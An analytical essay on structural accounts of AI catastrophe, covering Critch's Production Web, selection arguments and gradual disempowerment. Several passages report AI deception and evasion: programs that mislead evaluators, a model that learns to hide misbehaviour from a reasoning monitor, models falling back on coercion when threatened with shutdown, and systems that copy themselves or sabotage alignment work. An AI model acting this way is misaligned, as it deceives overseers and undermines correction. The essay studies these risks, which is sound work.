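It can also be difficult to tell a robust pattern from a habit when nobody departs from it. Every company in the industry might send its invoices on the last day of the month, yet lose nothing by choosing another day. An accidental departure can help distinguish the two. If a software failure forced one company to use human buyers for a month, its order book would show whether anything was maintaining the pattern.

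### Natural selection or domestication

Hendrycks relies on actual selection. He expects AI systems to meet Lewontin's conditions easily, since armies, companies and private users will want different systems, developers will build new versions from old ones, and some versions will attract more users than others. He argues that this will favour selfish systems, whose behaviour spreads their own information at the expense of others, intentionally or not. For example, a system told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told not to break it, so it will tend to do better. Even if some developers build altruistic systems, he expects others to build less altruistic ones that outcompete them.

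Hendrycks's argument, like Critch's, does not depend on who makes the mistakes. He complains that earlier accounts of AI risk depend on a flaw in training, and therefore on "fragile mechanisms instead of robust processes". He leaves open how intense the selection will be, which depends on how fast AI systems change, how much they vary, and how fiercely companies and states compete.

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows, because the conditions do not specify who or what does the selecting. They argue that Hendrycks shows there will be selection in this minimal sense, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection in the wild. Dogs meet the same conditions, yet people have bred many of them to be meek and obedient, and often kill those that attack humans. Biologists usually call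 a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. People decide which AI systems to develop and release, and GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild, so AI is still domesticated by this standard.

Boudry and Friederich find other differences from ordinary evolution. Engineers can make large, deliberate changes instead of waiting for small random ones, and companies borrow ideas from one another, which mixes the lines of descent. They do not claim that domesticated AI would be safe, since people also breed fighting dogs and an army might choose its systems for lethality. They do agree with Hendrycks that AI systems might "go feral" by copying themselves without supervision and competing for resources.

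Hendrycks had anticipated part of this reply. He argued that a developer who selects against selfishness may make its systems less competitive, and that other developers can still build selfish ones. Boudry and Friederich answer that competition sometimes improves safety. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and the security failures exposed by the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became much safer, although some early critics had expected competition to erode its standards.

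The airline example works because passengers bear the risk and know it. Customers of the Production Web receive cheap goods while the harm builds up for everybody, so they have much less reason to switch. Domestication also doesn't guarantee that breeders will like the overall result. People fully control pug breeding, yet competition to produce flatter faces has left many pugs struggling to breathe. Boudry and Friederich weaken the case that AI will evolve a lust for power. But the companies that choose among AI systems still compete, and Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that this competition can have results that none of the companies intended.

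*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that people select AI for usefulness, which makes it submissive or sycophantic, and that nothing in this selection or in the learning algorithms would produce a desire for power. Boudry and Friederich are more cautious, because they set aside a separate argument that power is useful for almost any goal a system might have. A sycophantic system can also do damage without wanting power. An AI chief executive that tells its board only what the directors like to hear could lead the company in any direction.

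Harris shows how deception could spread even while people choose which programs reproduce. Suppose evaluators score each program by its real ability plus however much it misleads them. A program with an ability of 7 that misleads them by 2 points beats an honest program with an ability of 8. Programs that are both able and misleading score highest, so selection favours both traits. Boudry and Friederich object to similar scenarios on the grounds that a system would already have to be selfish before it hid its motives from its breeders. Harris's result doesn't depend on the program having a motive, because it is enough that people overrate it. He suggests using objective tests instead of human judgement to decide which programs reproduce, though his model leaves out communication between AI systems and how they might adjust to human behaviour.

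*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) presents a model in which selection can also favour AI systems that help people. An aligned copy of a system spends resources on serving humans, while a self-directed copy uses everything to replicate. Because copies of one system share software and equipment, a single failure can stop them all, and people may prefer to restart the ones that have helped them. Serving humans therefore leaves a copy with fewer resources for replication but may improve its chance of being restarted after a failure.

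In a simplified example, self-directed copies double in number in an ordinary year, while aligned copies only replace themselves. Every fourth year all the copies fail, and people restart only the aligned ones. An entirely self-directed system dies out at the first failure, and an entirely aligned one never grows. A system that divides its copies equally between the two kinds each year grows by 50% in each ordinary year and loses half its copies in the failure, which leaves it 69% larger after four years. But if people can't tell the copies apart and restart half of each kind, the entirely self-directed system does best, growing to four times its size over the same four years.

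Lo and Zhao find that the advantage of alignment disappears if people target their help too inaccurately or if AI systems can repair themselves. It also weakens as the number of AI systems grows, because people have only so much help to give. Penalties must be large enough to discourage self-directed behaviour, but if they are too large, a system may gain more by appearing to comply. Lo and Zhao cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025), in which strong pressure against misbehaviour visible in a model's reasoning taught the model to conceal it. Even when selection favours some alignment in Lo and Zhao's model, it may not favour enough for humans to survive.

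These results come from a model, and nobody has measured how accurately people reward helpful AI systems or how much the systems depend on those rewards. But the model suggests that selection has no fixed direction, because the same AI systems, in the same competition for computing power, evolve differently depending on how carefully people choose which ones to help. People may also stop being careful, since checking AI systems takes time and money, and if everyone shares the benefits equally, those who leave the checking to others come out ahead. Selection among humans could then remove the behaviour that kept the AI systems aligned.

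### How far the objection succeeds

If "selection" means any process whose result nobody intended, all of Critch's examples of disaster qualify, but the word no longer explains how they work. If it means elimination, the objection doesn't apply to Flash War and applies to only part of the Production Web. The objection is much stronger against Critch's conjecture that aligning particular AI systems or companies would not prevent human extinction. A company with new goals can disregard an incentive, and enough such companies can abandon a convention, but elimination can remove a company whatever its goals. Recruitment keeps out candidates with the wrong goals, and training can change goals.

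Suppose some companies in the Production Web firmly refuse to use up the drinking water. If people still die of thirst, the likely reasons are that these companies lost their business to others that were willing to use it up, never got started, or replaced their software with a version that was willing. Calling this a robust agent-agnostic process adds little to an explanation by selection and training, except that we must specify which changes of agents the process would survive.

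Explaining an outcome by selection also requires showing that the refusal puts a company at a substantial disadvantage. If refusing cut a company's yearly growth only from 5% to 4.9%, the companies that refused would take about 2,300 years to fall from half of combined sales to a tenth.

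## What it takes to combine a structural and an agent-centred explanation

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch offers two explanations of how humanity would have died if one of his Production Web stories came true. In the agent-focused explanation, many agents caused it together, each playing a significant part and none bearing the main responsibility. In the agent-agnostic one, competitive pressure to produce led to processes that gradually excluded people from controlling the world, and eventually from existing. He likens the two views to chemistry and biology.

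The structural and agent-centred explanations can both be true, but any two true statements are compatible, even unrelated ones such as "the man died of a heart attack" and "the man wore size 43 shoes". Critch also makes the two explanations easier to reconcile by leaving the agents' goals out of the agent-centred one, so someone who thought goals made no difference could accept it. Christiano and Shulman disagreed with him precisely about goals, because they expected aligned AI systems to prevent the ending.

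Critch makes the stronger claim that each view suggests its own intervention and that both interventions are "arguably necessary". He admits that the structural intervention, easing competition, needs more work, because nobody has established how much competitive pressure is tolerable in a given industry, or what would convince its companies that a new way of dealing with one another was more cooperative. In the comments he connects the two more closely, describing the problem as a failure to cooperate on alignment, which people can solve only by being good at both cooperation and alignment.

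Chemical and biological explanations can also combine into one. A biologist can describe a failing heart, and a chemist can describe the shortage of oxygen in its muscle. Biochemists can connect the two. Muscle that lacks oxygen contracts weakly, so the heart pumps less blood and even less oxygen reaches the muscle. The equivalent for AI would be a single model of how competition changes the goals of AI systems and their owners, and how those goals change the competition. Critch's post has no such model, but his stories contain pieces of one. Developers tune the management software for productive business practices, so the market shapes its goals. In version 1d, the autonomous organisations give homeowners cars and yachts to discourage regulation, so their goals also shape the market.

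### How competition can explain what one company did

If one company in the web drains the last reservoir, its decision seems to explain why the water is gone, and it is unclear what competition could add to the explanation. Philosophers face a similar puzzle about the mind. If physical events in the brain fully cause a person's arm to rise, the person's beliefs seem to have no causal role.

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit, whose idea of virtual selection came up earlier, proposed an answer in a 1990 essay, reprinted as *Program Explanation* (2024). They argue that a property can be causally relevant to an effect without being causally efficacious, that is, without itself producing the effect. In an example they use elsewhere, someone heats water in a closed flask until the glass cracks. The glass cracks because a molecule hits it hard enough to break a bond, so the molecule's momentum is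 efficacious. The water's temperature is not efficacious, but it makes it almost certain that some molecule will hit the glass that hard. Jackson and Pettit say that the temperature "programs for" the crack, much as a computer program ensures a result that the currents in the machine produce.

The philosopher Alan Garfinkel gave a similar example in 1981. A fox eats a rabbit that happened to cross its path. If there are many foxes nearby, another would probably have caught the rabbit on a different path. We need the details of the encounter to know which fox to blame, but the number of foxes is more useful for working out how to protect rabbits.

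Competition plays the same part in the spread of automation. If one chief executive hesitates to buy the management software, another will buy it, so we can predict that somebody will without knowing who. The end of the story, where the software uses up people's drinking water, is harder to explain by competition. Suppose 500 companies each have an independent 1% chance of running on software that would do this. The chance that at least one of them does is 99.3%. If better alignment reduced each company's chance to 0.01%, the chance that at least one does would fall to 4.9%, even if the companies competed just as hard. Competition makes this outcome likely only for certain kinds of agents, just as a large fox population endangers rabbits only if the foxes eat rabbits.

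Structure also matters in another way. If all 500 companies bought identical software from one supplier, there would be only a 1% chance that any of them would drain the reservoirs, but if one would, they all would. One willing company might also do limited damage. Unlike a molecule that starts a crack running through the flask, it would have to outgrow its rivals or evade its government before it could exhaust a country's water.

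Even if an outcome stays the same when the agents are replaced, the structure may not have caused it. Suppose every company in the web had blue offices. The water would run out whichever shade of blue each company chose, but the colour would not be the cause, because the water would also run out if the offices were green. The replacement test changes only the agents, so to find out what competition contributes, we also have to change the competition.

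### Changing one factor at a time

According to interventionist accounts of causation, one thing causes another if changing the first, while holding fixed everything else that independently affects the second, would change the second or its probability. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle up wouldn't prevent the storm. Applying this test to the Production Web requires two comparisons, one that changes only the alignment of the AI systems and one that changes only the competition.

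Critch's four versions include neither comparison, because all of them have intense competition and inadequately aligned systems. We have only arguments about the missing cases, and competition is difficult to change on its own if it also affects alignment. In Critch's example of the automated chief executive, the directors stop holding check-ins because their rivals are faster, so easing the competition might bring back the check-ins and improve the system's alignment.

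In a hypothetical case, a company's software has a 10% chance of a dangerous fault, because the directors skip checks to keep up with rivals. Half of such faults lead to disaster, because the schedule leaves no time to stop and investigate, so the risk of disaster is 5%. If competition eased, more checks would cut the chance of a fault to 4%, and a looser schedule would let people catch three out of four faults before they caused a disaster, so the risk would be 1%. If competition eased but the software stayed as faulty as before, the risk would be 2.5%. Of the four percentage points that easing competition removes, 2.5 come directly from the looser schedule and 1.5 from better software. An alignment researcher could credit those 1.5 points to the better software, and an antitrust lawyer could credit them to the eased competition that led to it.

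Effects can also run in both directions. Let *x* be how far companies' AI systems have drifted from what their owners want, and *y* the intensity of competition, both measured as distances above a normal level. Suppose half of each excess disappears every year, but competition adds to drift and drift adds to competition, for instance because misaligned companies lobby for looser rules. Then next year's values are

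*x*′ = 0.5*x* + *ay* and *y*′ = 0.5*y* + *bx*,

where *a* is the strength of the effect of competition on alignment, and *b* that of the effect of alignment on competition. In the long run, both excesses are multiplied each year by 0.5 + √(*ab*). If *a* and *b* are both 0.6, this factor is 1.1, and a small disturbance doubles in a little over seven years. Halving either *a* or *b* reduces the factor to about 0.92, and the disturbance dies away.

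Unlike a list of interventions, this toy model shows that whether a disturbance grows depends on the product of the two effects, so we could not predict it by studying only the AI systems or only the market. Researchers would have to measure how much alignment declines when competition intensifies, and how much competition intensifies when alignment declines.

Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026), in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, explain differently how structure shapes the behaviour of agents. A language model learns from laws, contracts, negotiations and disputes, and therefore from how people treat one another when one side has much more power. They use a theory by the anthropologist Alan Fiske, in which people deal with one another through sharing, rank, equal exchange or price. Blackmail combines rank with price, because the blackmailer can impose terms and charges for silence. In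 their view, training on human feedback makes cooperative patterns more prominent but does not remove the coercive ones, and a model may fall back on coercion when the stakes are high or someone threatens to shut it down. They therefore advise paying attention to incentives and to the situations in which people use AI, as well as to the models themselves.

Sornette and colleagues make a conceptual argument and do not measure how often unequal power in the training text leads a model to use coercion. They mostly use "structure" to mean patterns in past human dealings, whereas Critch uses it to mean competition between the companies using the software. If two models trained on much the same text behaved differently in the same situation, the patterns in that text could not explain the difference. Sornette and colleagues also expect AI to change society by removing delays that have allowed people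 to live with inconsistent values and rules. But this effect comes from the speed and power of AI and would not require the systems to have any particular goals.

### Dividing the responsibility

Critch told Christiano that if humanity stayed on track to survive, it would be mostly because of technical progress on bargaining, cooperation and governance. He suggested defining "mostly because of" by the Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation. To calculate it, we add the factors one at a time, record how much each adds to the result, and average these amounts over every possible order. The same method can divide responsibility for a catastrophe.

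Suppose catastrophe is certain if AI systems are misaligned and competition is intense, and impossible otherwise. If the two factors are added one at a time, only the second changes the probability of catastrophe, raising it from zero to one. Each factor comes second in one of the two possible orders, so averaging over the orders gives each a share of one half.

The shares can differ if either factor is dangerous by itself. The figures in this table are illustrative probabilities of catastrophe.

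| | Mild competition | Intense competition |
|---|---|---|
| **Aligned systems** | 0 | 0.2 |
| **Misaligned systems** | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Starting from aligned systems and mild competition, misalignment adds 0.3 to the risk if it is introduced first and 0.7 if it is introduced second, so its share is the average, 0.5. Competition adds 0.2 if it is introduced first and 0.6 if second, so its share is 0.4. The two shares sum to the full risk of 0.9. Of this, 0.4 arises only when both factors are present, and the Shapley value divides that part equally between them. The equal division is a rule of fairness and is not evidence about how the catastrophe happens.

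The Shapley value also helps make sense of Critch's agent-focused explanation, in which every company plays a significant part and none is mainly responsible. If 100 identical companies draw on a reservoir that runs dry whenever at least 60 of them use it, stopping any one company would not prevent it from running dry. None of them therefore makes a difference by the interventionist test, applied to one company at a time, but the Shapley value still assigns each company 1% of the responsibility.

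However, the shares depend on how we list the factors. We could divide competition into rivalry between companies and rivalry between states. If catastrophe required both, as well as misalignment, each factor would get a third, so misalignment's share would fall from a half even though nothing in the world had changed.

Rohin Shah reviewed Critch's stories together with Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* and found both to be plausible descriptions of how things could go wrong. He thought that coordination failures and alignment failures each made the stories much more plausible, and that eliminating either, or making it much less severe, would leave the stories not very plausible. On his view, the table's risks from misalignment alone and from competition alone would both be close to zero, and the shares would be close to equal.

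Critch agreed with this assessment, but he also claimed that both kinds of intervention are arguably necessary. These positions are hard to reconcile, because if removing either failure is enough, the success of one intervention makes the other unnecessary. They are compatible if people can only partly solve each problem.

A researcher also can't use the shares to decide which problem to work on. In the table, eliminating misalignment would reduce the risk by 0.7, and easing competition would reduce it by 0.6. These reductions add up to more than 0.9 because the two interventions would prevent some of the same catastrophes. Cost matters too. Making misalignment one percentage point less likely would reduce the risk by 0.7 points. If the same money could make intense competition two points less likely, the risk would fall by 1.2 points, even though competition has the smaller share.

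Progress on one problem can reduce the value of work on the other. If earlier research had made misalignment only 10% likely, easing competition would reduce the risk by 0.24 instead of 0.6. Shah guessed that technical researchers would do somewhat more good by working on alignment if all else were equal, but he thought their interest in a topic mattered more. Critch enthusiastically agreed about the importance of interest.

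### Aligning systems and changing the rules

Alignment research can help whichever companies come to dominate, but only if they use the results. Researchers call the loss of performance or profit from using an aligned system the "alignment tax". One commenter on Critch's post noted that people can both reduce this tax and make companies more willing to accept it.

Sometimes neither approach works alone. Suppose aligned management software reduces a company's profit by 10%, and fines for using the unaligned version would cost it 5%. The company will choose the unaligned version and pay the fines. If researchers reduce this alignment tax to 4% but there are no fines, it will still choose the unaligned version. With both measures, the aligned version is cheaper. Each measure makes the other more valuable, so "complementary" describes this case better than it describes Shah's view, where success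 on one problem makes the other less urgent.

Fines, a simple case of mechanism design, require an authority that can enforce them and inspectors who can tell aligned software from software that only appears aligned. A government that wants to change the incentives may therefore need progress in alignment research first.

Gilbert's proposal of new antitrust enforcement against AI companies could work for or against Critch's aim. Antitrust authorities usually try to increase competition, which can add to the pressure to produce that Critch wants to reduce. Splitting a large automated company into ten would give customers more choice and make it harder for any one company to resist the government, but competition might also lead the ten boards to stop checking their software. Authorities could reduce this conflict by allowing companies to agree on safety checks while still forbidding price-fixing.

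Critch's research recommendations include multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several AI systems learn while interacting, and social choice, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. He also mentions fairness and transparency. He cites smart contracts, programs that carry out an agreement automatically and let each party inspect the terms in advance, as an early example of how technical ideas can help cooperation. He stresses that he does not expect blockchains, the shared ledgers on which these programs run, to save the world.

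Christiano thought that coordination among reasonably aligned AI systems would be much like coordination among people, so he preferred to help existing people and institutions cooperate. Critch replied that Christiano might be underestimating how much technical work could help them. Christiano also thought that cooperation in general helps people deal with problems but brings future problems forward, because human activity causes most of them. On that basis, he ranked better cooperation above giving people bigger brains and below giving them more accurate beliefs, and Critch agreed.

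Better cooperation between AI systems could also leave people worse off. In version 1d, the three organisations that cover the Earth with factories avoid a conflict by agreeing to divide the planet and the space above it into three sectors, but no human is a party to the agreement. Cooperation research would help people in this situation only if it gave them, or systems that faithfully represented them, a place in the negotiations and enough power to refuse.

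Critch endorses a proposal by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield for regulatory markets, which he interprets as an attempt to create a robust agent-agnostic process that protects society. Private regulators would compete to sell oversight to AI companies. A government would set the results that the regulators must achieve and license those that achieve them. Such a market could keep pace with technology better than a single public agency, and it would not depend on any one regulator. If a regulator went bankrupt or lost its licence, another could take over its customers.

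Competition between regulators could also select for lenient ones. Before the financial crisis of 2008, issuers of mortgage bonds paid the agencies that rated the bonds, and many bonds with top ratings later failed. The government's check on results is the control loop that would have to prevent this, by taking licences away from lenient regulators. In most versions of the Production Web, governments cannot follow what the companies are doing. If governments also couldn't tell which regulators were succeeding, companies would choose the cheapest and least demanding ones.

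### Whether structure distracts from agency

Adam Shimi valued Critch's post because it showed that a catastrophe does not require an agent to take over the world, and he had everyone he mentored on alignment study it. Another commenter replied that "the bulk of the problem IS about agency" and called the post a distraction. The commenter accepted that Critch had shown the structural problems to be real and important, but thought that other problems were the biggest. That the two explanations are complementary does not answer this objection, because a researcher who spends a year on competition cannot spend that year on power-seeking AI systems.

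The strength of the objection depends on what kind of AI people build. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* outlines four scenarios, which differ in whether agency and power-seeking are default outcomes of developing transformative AI. It also discusses Eric Drexler's model of comprehensive AI services, in which superhuman abilities may come from many narrow systems instead of one general agent. If AI developed that way, few systems would be capable of a takeover, and rivalry among the people and companies using them would matter more. If power-seeking agents were the default, a single one might cause a catastrophe even without competition, and easing competition would mainly give researchers more time.

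Sornette and his co-authors make almost the reverse complaint. They think attention to sentient machines or alien objectives can obscure the more immediate danger that AI will use familiar human strategies, including threats, at much greater speed and scale.

In *Clarifying AI X-risk* (2022), researchers at DeepMind tried to fit both kinds of story into one scheme, which sorts accounts of AI catastrophe by the technical cause of the misalignment and by the path from misalignment to disaster. Its companion, *Threat Model Literature Review*, covers ten accounts, and in eight of them the path is power-seeking by a misaligned system. The two exceptions are Critch's story and the first part of Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like*, in which AI systems pursue easily measured goals and human values gradually lose their influence. The review lists the cause in Critch's story as specification gaming,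 in which a system does well on its given objective without doing what its developers wanted, and the path as the interaction of multiple systems.

The reviewers found Critch's story plausible because societies already have similar problems without advanced AI, and they gave fossil fuel companies as an example. As a weakness, they cited several commenters' view that such failures would not threaten humanity's existence if each AI system were aligned with its principal. This counts as a weakness partly because the reviewers judged every account by its usefulness for choosing alignment research projects. It might not count as one for a government deciding how to regulate competition.

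The scheme gives Critch's story an agent-centred cause and a structural path, combining the two more explicitly than his post does. *Cheat sheet of AI X-risk* objects that the scheme does not describe the technical causes in some of the accounts with the right nuance. The order of the categories also fits Critch's story poorly. The scheme puts misalignment before interaction, but the directors who give up their check-ins do so because of their rivals, so in that example the interaction causes the misalignment.

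## Gradual disempowerment without a takeover

Most of the accounts the DeepMind researchers reviewed end in disaster because a misaligned AI system seeks power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose their influence even if no AI system seeks power. One of its co-authors is David Krueger, who wrote ARCHES with Critch. The paper counts the production web in Critch and Russell's taxonomy as the same scenario. The paper adds an explanation of why economies and governments serve people now and why they might stop.

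Kulveit and colleagues call an economy, a state or a culture aligned to the degree that it satisfies what people want. People keep these systems aligned partly on purpose, by voting, striking or boycotting a company. They also do it without trying, because an economy needs workers and customers, an army needs soldiers, and a religion needs followers. This second kind of control is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it. AI would remove it by doing the work people do now. It would also weaken deliberate control, since a strike doesn't threaten an employer who doesn't need the strikers.

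In the United States, wages have made up about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of it. People therefore supply most of what the economy uses and buy most of what it makes. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to other tasks. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete for those other tasks too. An employer can copy an AI system cheaply, run it day and night, and avoid the payroll taxes and safety rules that come with human staff. Expecting automation can also hasten it. A student who thinks software will do the accounts by the time she graduates has less reason to study accounting, and companies then find fewer accountants to hire.

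### From wages to political leverage

An example with invented figures shows how people who lose economic power could also lose political power. Suppose a country produces €100 billion worth of goods a year, of which workers receive €60 billion and the owners of capital €40 billion. The government taxes both at 30%, so it collects €18 billion from wages and €12 billion from capital. If the workers strike, the government loses the €18 billion and much of the €12 billion, because the factories stand idle without them.

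AI then triples output to €300 billion but reduces wages to €15 billion. At the same tax rate, the government collects €90 billion, of which only €4.5 billion, or 5%, comes from wages. A general strike would hardly affect its budget. Suppose the government pays the workers €45 billion a year to replace their lost wages. Their income after tax rises from €42 billion to €55.5 billion, and the government still has €45 billion for everything else, 50% more than before. But the government can now cut off four-fifths of the workers' income, and the workers have lost one of their best means of objecting.

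Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting a burden. People use the state to correct the economy, and so come to depend on the state just as it stops depending on them. The paper calls what happens to the workers in the example relative disempowerment, because they are richer than before but have less influence. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because automated businesses outbid them for land and energy.

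Each step in the chain has a different cause. Incentives, backed by elimination, drive wages down, because a company that pays people for work that software does more cheaply loses money until it stops or closes. The change in tax revenue follows arithmetically from the fall in wages. The loss of leverage fits none of the four mechanisms that can preserve an outcome when the agents change. The government's need for workers gave it a reason to change course when it neglected them, and AI breaks this control loop by removing the need.

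If a government no longer depended on its citizens, nothing would stop it from neglecting them, but that would not by itself cause the neglect. To explain why neglect would start, Kulveit and colleagues need other pressures. They argue that institutions already reward some things that harm people, and that AI systems would pursue those rewards more effectively. They also expect states that keep human officials and soldiers to lose ground to states that automate those roles.

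Their evidence for the last step is the "rentier state", which lives on oil or similar revenue and can more easily ignore its citizens because it hardly taxes them. This evidence suggests that the step does not fully pass the replacement test. Norway was a well-established democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, so the people in office and the institutions they inherit can affect the outcome. But Norway still needed its citizens as soldiers, police and officials, and a fully automated state would not.

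*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a commentary that finds the argument even stronger than the paper claims, also doubts that taxes matter much. It argues that people's leverage comes from what they can do to a government that mistreats them, such as refusing to work or rebelling. If that is right, automating the army and police is the step to watch, which Kulveit and colleagues also discuss. Human soldiers can refuse an order or overthrow the government that gave it, and rulers have to be careful about harming those soldiers' families.

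The chain also assumes that AI takes over nearly all the work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both the paper and an account by Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms from AI accumulate, for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. The assumption matters because partial automation could strengthen workers' position. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues include, wages rise as AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it takes over the last. If progress stopped while wages were rising, employers would still need people and would pay them more than before.

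### Ideas that outlive their followers

The argument about culture also assumes that AI makes culture less dependent on people. Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas and customs as variants that compete for followers. Some, such as good recipes, spread because they are useful, while others exploit people's weaknesses. The harm has been limited because a belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. If AI systems write, spread and increasingly consume culture, such a belief could survive without those communities.

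The paper's example of an idea that spreads through machines is Sydney, a moody and sometimes manipulative character that users of Microsoft's Bing Chat encountered in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, journalists wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies then adopted the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, and companies now usually adjust their products to keep it from appearing. The episode therefore also shows that people can select against a pattern they dislike, as long as they notice it and have a reason to act.

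Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between the domains can do harm as easily as good, so we can't count on a healthy culture to correct the state, or on the state to correct the market. The tobacco industry, for example, spent its profits on lobbying politicians and shaping public attitudes to smoking. Correcting a problem in one domain can also create one in another. A government that protects its citizens from manipulative AI content has to decide what they may see, which makes it harder for voters to judge that government.

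But the same connections could keep all three domains healthy, since they are fairly healthy now. As in the toy model of competition and alignment, small losses grow only if the links that amplify them are stronger than whatever corrects them. The paper lists links in all six directions between economy, state and culture but does not estimate how strong they are. It proposes some initial measurements, such as the share of output that goes to AI and the share of major company decisions that AI systems make.

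### Owners without wages

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes by a critic who had spent a couple of days with the paper, argues that even if nobody earns a wage, the income workers lose will go to the owners of capital, who are people. Capable AI could invest the money for them. If AI systems did earn wages, making more of them would be so cheap that competition might push those wages down to the cost of running the machines, and governments could tax anything above that. In the example above, the owners' income rises from €40 billion to €285 billion before tax, so wealth becomes highly concentrated but still belongs to people.

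In the comments, Kulveit replied that it is hard to keep owning a representative share of an economy that is changing radically. His paper cites the English landed aristocracy, who lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting with most of the advantages. He also said that property rights depend on a state that enforces them, and that owners may have little control over income collected in their name. His example was His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority. Medieval kings had considerable control over customs duties and could spend the proceeds, but today's king cannot spend what is collected in his name.

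The critic pointed out that property already depends entirely on the state. Another participant answered that the danger grows when people have nothing but their property to live on. Someone with a job can survive the theft of her savings, but a pensioner who loses her pension may not.

One commenter objected to the royal example. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, James II was deposed, and later British kings gave up their remaining powers knowing what had happened to the others. The commenter concluded that the equivalent for AI would be a violent takeover in some countries and surrender in the rest, which is much closer to the usual takeover story. The commenter accepted that persuasion had also played some part, since most of the best writers were commoners and even the court of Louis XVI read Voltaire. But if AI made good writing cheap, people who wanted to keep human control could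 probably produce material about as engaging as their opponents', even with far less money.

*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* argues that the paper must also assume that owners will let their AI systems act on their own because supervised systems are slower. Owning a system would then no longer mean controlling it. The commentary attributes the opposite view, that people will own and therefore control every AI system, to the economist Tyler Cowen. But an owner could tell her system to make as much money as possible, never check on it, and still be rich, provided that the system hands over the profits.

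*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* therefore concludes that the most convincing accounts of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding most of the power. The second outcome would still disempower almost everyone, since people without wages or leverage have little influence over what happens to them, whoever is in charge. It would be less likely to end in extinction, because the people in power would also need air and water. If alignment is solved, the critic guesses that the disempowerment of all humans is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

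### Warnings that people may not act on

In a LessWrong forum discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, a commenter repeated the objection that Kosoy and Christiano had made to Critch in 2021, that AI systems aligned with little sacrifice would help people avoid the worst. A co-author called this a good objection and accepted that aligning systems with their designers' intentions might be enough, but still worried that coordination would be difficult. People will probably reach agreements if doing so is easy, but if it is hard, they might "walk into a trap with eyes wide open."

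Opinions differ on how hard it would be to coordinate against gradual disempowerment. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* shares Shulman's view that the leaders are few enough to reach a deal, and puts their number at a few dozen across the leading states and AI companies. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* argues that if people can't agree to pause the development of AI, they will find it far harder to limit its use, which involves every company and government. Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxes on AI revenue, required human oversight and limits on what AI systems may own, but regard these measures mostly as stopgaps. If only some countries adopt them, the most powerful economies may end up in the countries whose people have the least influence.

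Another participant imagined two rival groups of people, each with its own AI. Group A asks its AI to make the group as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Group B asks for the same thing but insists that its people stay in charge. If only the more powerful group survives, it will be A, but its people will no longer be in control. The original objector asked why only one group could survive, and thought the main disagreement was whether keeping people in charge puts a group at a one-time disadvantage or a continuing one.

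A one-time loss reduces B's share far less than a continual one. Suppose the groups start out equal, B loses 10% of its power once, and both then grow at the same rate. B keeps 47% of their combined power indefinitely. A continual loss would keep shrinking B's share, as it did for the company whose growth human control slowed by a tenth. Merely keeping people alive should not take so much. In the same discussion, the objector estimated that feeding everyone takes about 1% of the world's output. Someone replied that living as comfortably as today would take something like 100% of today's output, but only 10% of output if it grew tenfold.

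Advice can also fail because people don't want it. A participant proposed a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", which says that an AI system that satisfies unwise people's preferences will not make them wise. Suppose a director prefers not to hear that her strategy is dangerous, her AI system respects this, and disaster follows. Christiano would infer that the system was misaligned. But the director's preferences to survive and to be left in peace conflict, and the system may have satisfied the one she expressed.

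Someone else answered that people who do take advice would keep their share of influence. Even if only 1% of people listened, human influence over the future would fall a hundredfold, but only once. This argument applies to dividing up resources, but it is little help in stopping a race. If half the governments let their advisers negotiate a treaty on AI oversight and the other half refuse, the race continues. A hundredth of the world's resources would also be worth little to people if the race used up the air they need to breathe.

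### Whom the systems serve

Much of this argument depends on what "aligned" means. In a comment on the critique, Kulveit said his argument holds even if each system does what its developer wants and approves, and resolves conflicts among those wants without egregious mistakes. He conceded that it would not hold if "aligned" meant doing what humanity as a whole would want after ideal reflection. The critic still disagreed under the first, weaker definition, replying that this kind of alignment would already be enough to make gradual disempowerment much less worrying than AI that seeks power.

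Kulveit expects most powerful AI systems to serve institutions rather than the individuals who lead them. If a government's AI serves the state in general, ministers may end up approving whatever it proposes. If it serves the president personally, the country becomes a dictatorship. The critic asked why ministers who saw this coming wouldn't change the system's goals, and why a system that served the state wouldn't protect its citizens, since that is one of the state's formal purposes. Kulveit believes that even today, people at the top of large organisations serve the organisation more than they direct it. A chief executive who proposes to shrink the company to protect the public may soon lose her job. That would be an example of recruitment, and replacing any one chief executive wouldn't change the outcome.

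The story is most distinctive if AI is somewhat misaligned but does not seek power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* doubts that this condition would last. Companies could set millions of AI systems to work on alignment for years, each thinking more than 100 times as fast as a person. Reasonably well-aligned systems would probably improve matters, and if the systems instead sabotaged the work, the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover.

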